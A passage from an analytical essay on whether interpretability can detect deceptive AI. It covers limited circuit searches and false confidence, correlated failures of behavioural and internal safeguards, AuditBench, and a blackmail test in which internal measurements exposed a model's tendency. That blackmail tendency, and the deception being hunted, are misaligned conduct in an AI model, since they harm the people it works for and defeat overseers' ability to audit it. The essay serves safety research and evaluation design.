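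Amodei's best reply is the speed of recent progress. He pointed out in 2025 that a year earlier nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its reasoning. This makes further progress plausible but doesn't show that complete understanding is possible. The J-lens gives some support to each side. An interpretability team developed it, but it reads a model's general dispositions without working out every circuit, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. If someone used a detailed account of a large model's circuits to predict a dangerous failure that broader methods had missed, that would be strong evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott's view.

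### False confidence

Barez and colleagues think that false confidence may be the most insidious risk. Suppose that researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If they started with a 10% probability that it existed, thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and would certainly recognise it, the probability after the search would be

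$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 0.072.$$

The search has reduced the probability only from 10% to about 7%. In a real search, researchers may not recognise what they find, so the reduction should be even smaller.

Separation could make negative results easier to misread. Specialists may know that "we found no deception circuit" refers to a limited search, but a manager or regulator might take it to mean that the model is not deceptive. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of the model they examined and with which tools. Reports of searches on an SAE or a replacement model should also warn that the original network may use mechanisms the imitation lacks.

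In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a response to Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda rejects the argument that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, which he says he used to accept. He supports using interpretability as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

This is the best defence of the field's value for safety, but it depends on whether different safeguards fail in different cases. If $A$ is the event that behavioural tests miss a problem and $B$ the event that internal measurements miss it, then

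$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of problems and internal measurements miss 50%. If the failures are independent, 10% of problems go undetected by both. But if internal measurements miss 90% of the problems that behavioural tests miss, 18% go undetected, so adding internal measurements helps very little.

The evidence is mixed on whether interpretability tools find problems that behavioural tests miss. The AuditBench models that were hardest to audit with the best prompting tools were also hard to audit with interpretability tools. In the blackmail test, however, internal measurements exposed a tendency that 180 ordinary runs had not. Auditors could settle the question by trying interpretability tools on problems that good behavioural tests had missed and measuring how often the tools find them.

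### Researchers who work in both fields

Safety researchers can leave interpretability as a separate field and still stay connected to it, because some people can work in both communities. Kuhn called such people bilinguals.

Samuel Marks, for example, works in both interpretability and safety evaluation. He led the hidden-objective experiment, contributed to AuditBench, and published a method for finding circuits made of SAE features. Someone in his position has to be careful with a phrase like "deception feature". An interpretability researcher may mean a direction that responds to text about deception, including fiction, while a safety evaluator may take the phrase to mean that the model is deceiving someone. The two communities can explain the difference to each other, so working in both is easier than it would be if their terms couldn't be translated. But researchers who do so still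 have to know what counts as good evidence in each.

Joint evaluations would help everyone else compare those standards. AuditBench is a good example because it tests interpretability and behavioural tools on the same targets, and its models and software are public. Future versions could use human specialists as well as automated investigators, include newer tools such as the J-lens, and test the tools on problems that arose in ordinary training instead of ones researchers implanted. Developers would also need to give outside auditors access to the internals of commercial models.

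Researchers can come to treat passing a shared test as a goal in itself. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and other researchers could tune theirs much more closely to the 14 known behaviours. New rounds of the test should therefore use unfamiliar behaviours chosen by people who are not entering tools.
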